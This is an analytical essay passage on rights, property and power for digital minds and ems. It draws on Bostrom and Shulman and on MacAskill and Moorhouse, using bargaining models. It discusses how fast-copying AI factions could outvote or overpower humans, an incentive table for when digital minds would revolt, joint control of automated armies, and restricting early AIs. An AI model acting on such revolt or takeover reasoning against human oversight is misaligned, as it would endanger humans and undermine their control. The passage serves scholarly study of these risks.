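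The model also assumes that everyone knows how strong everyone is, that removing a group costs nothing and that each group acts as a unit, which clans might not do. Powell shows that a leader may start a war that is bad for the leader's own side. Suppose a clan has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over 100, and the war would destroy 20. A united clan would accept any settlement above 48. But if its leaders take four-fifths of whatever the clan gets and their internal rivals take the rest, the leaders also care about staying in charge. Suppose they have only a 50 per cent chance of doing so if they settle, but would be secure after a victory. They then need a settlement of about 77 to do as well as by fighting. The other side would offer at most 68, so there is a war.

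### Who would enforce a promise to the weak

A constitution can entrench rights by requiring more than a simple majority to change them. But if votes follow strength, the faction that doubles every month would have two-thirds of them in just over four months. Requiring 99 per cent would protect the minority for less than six months more. Giving each group a veto would let it block legal changes however fast another group grew, but courts would still need someone to enforce their decisions. Bostrom and Shulman propose that several groups should jointly supervise and control any automated army. This would make it harder for one of them to seize power, provided it could not build a second army in secret. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that a company with the most advanced technology might be able to build an army very quickly.

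Property could support people who can no longer earn a living, but its protection depends on the state too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds made up most of the electorate, democratic principles would give them control of the system of property rights. Fast clans would also own property, so they might be reluctant to weaken the laws that protect it, but they could still pass a law that took property only from humans.

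Bostrom and Shulman worry that wars, revolutions and seizures of property might happen as often in digital time as they have in human history. If one happened every hundred subjective years in a society of kilo-ems, which run a thousand times as fast as humans, a human who lived to 80 would have to survive 800 of them. Even with a 99 per cent chance of keeping their property each time, that person would have only about a 0.03 per cent chance of keeping it throughout. Slow people therefore need far more stable institutions than any humans have had.

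Separate jurisdictions, with their own hardware and power supply, would let humans and slow ems govern themselves, but no higher authority would enforce a treaty between them and the fast society. Bostrom and Shulman think a race to grow, especially by using resources in space, may be more likely at first than a destructive war. If one society became overwhelmingly strong, it could then coerce the other with little loss to itself. Distance might help, since MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, but a human city next to a data centre would not have that protection.

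Shulman and Bostrom imagine a split that gives digital minds 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent, which would leave neither side with much reason to break the deal and fight for everything. They reckon that a total utilitarian should think it about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything, and that an ordinary human might think it more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times the size of the present economy. In their later propositions, they suggest that there is also a plausible, though weaker, case for letting humanity control a larger share, such as 10 per cent.

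Digital minds as a whole would have little to gain by breaking the split, since taking the human share would increase their resources by only about 0.01 per cent. Even a small risk of damage might deter them. But a clan with 0.001 per cent of all resources could become eleven times richer by taking that share. Other digital minds would have to stop the clan, and they would have little reason to, because they would lose very little if they did not.

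Shulman and Bostrom suggest keeping the deal in place by creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it and will design their successors to do the same. If these minds also controlled the weapons, they could solve the commitment problem. In the earlier example, the fast faction could put its army under their control, and they would hold the faction to its promise to take only 40 a year.

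Such a majority would have to control copying as well as weapons. If 99 per cent of minds supported the deal and the other 1 per cent doubled every month, the minority would outnumber the supporters in under seven months. The supporters' loyalty need not fade. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a regime could store a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. But a dictator could use the same method. Today's dictators depend on supporters who might abandon them, but they would not need those supporters if loyal AIs did the fighting and administration. Bostrom and Shulman accept that copied enforcers could make either minority rights or tyranny permanent.

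It may also be wrong to design minds to consent to a deal. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people might object to parents who genetically engineered their children's values. They reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and could perhaps avoid creating the inner conflicts that an engineered child might suffer. This reply is weaker for ems, because an em already has the preferences of the person whose brain was scanned, and a designer could leave those preferences unchanged.

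### Whether rights prevent a takeover or make one easier

All these protections are based on the assumption that digital minds might become strong enough to threaten humans. One response is to deny them political rights while humans still can. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that giving AIs more freedom could make a coordinated takeover much easier, because the AIs would start with more power. It could also speed up a gradual loss of human control. But they add that freedom could make AIs less likely to deceive people or seize power, since the AIs could pursue their goals openly and would have more to lose.

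Which effect is larger depends on the rights. Suppose humans and digital minds contest a prize worth 100, and each side would lose 20 in a war:

| Rights for digital minds | Their share in peace | Their chance of winning a war | What they expect from a revolt | What they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.3 | 10 | Revolt |
| Rights that add some strength | 40 | 0.5 | 30 | Peace |
| Rights that add a lot of strength | 40 | 0.7 | 50 | Revolt |

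Rights make revolt less attractive if they improve life in peace more than they improve the prospects of a war. Protection from torture, for example, could make a digital mind's life much better without making the mind much stronger. Wages and property would improve both its life and its strength, since a clan could spend its savings on weapons. Unlimited copying, control of the army and one vote for each copy would add the most strength. A government could therefore start with protections and add political power later.

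But humans might refuse to give digital minds even limited rights if they feared this would lead to rule by copies. Acemoglu gives the example of an elite that prefers constitutional monarchy to absolute rule and likes full democracy least. The middle class would control the constitutional monarchy and turn it into a full democracy, so a farsighted elite keeps absolute rule, even though both groups would prefer constitutional monarchy. Humans could make the same choice unless digital minds could credibly promise to stop at limited rights.

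Opponents of this policy can reply that it would create the abused lower caste that Bostrom and Shulman want to prevent, and that this caste would have strong reasons to revolt. Ems might be especially resentful because many would remember voting as humans. However, their resentment is dangerous to humans only if they can act on it. If humans could pause any em at any time, they might deny ems rights for a long time at little risk to themselves. The argument from human safety would then be weak, but the moral argument would be at its strongest, because ems would have no other protection.

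Bostrom and Shulman suggest a compromise for the most dangerous period. Humans could restrict early AIs for public safety, save copies of them, and compensate them once law enforcement for digital minds was reliable. This would separate the need for safety from the question of what humans owe the AIs. But it would also reverse the commitment problem, since the AIs would have to trust humans to compensate them after the danger that led to the restrictions had passed.
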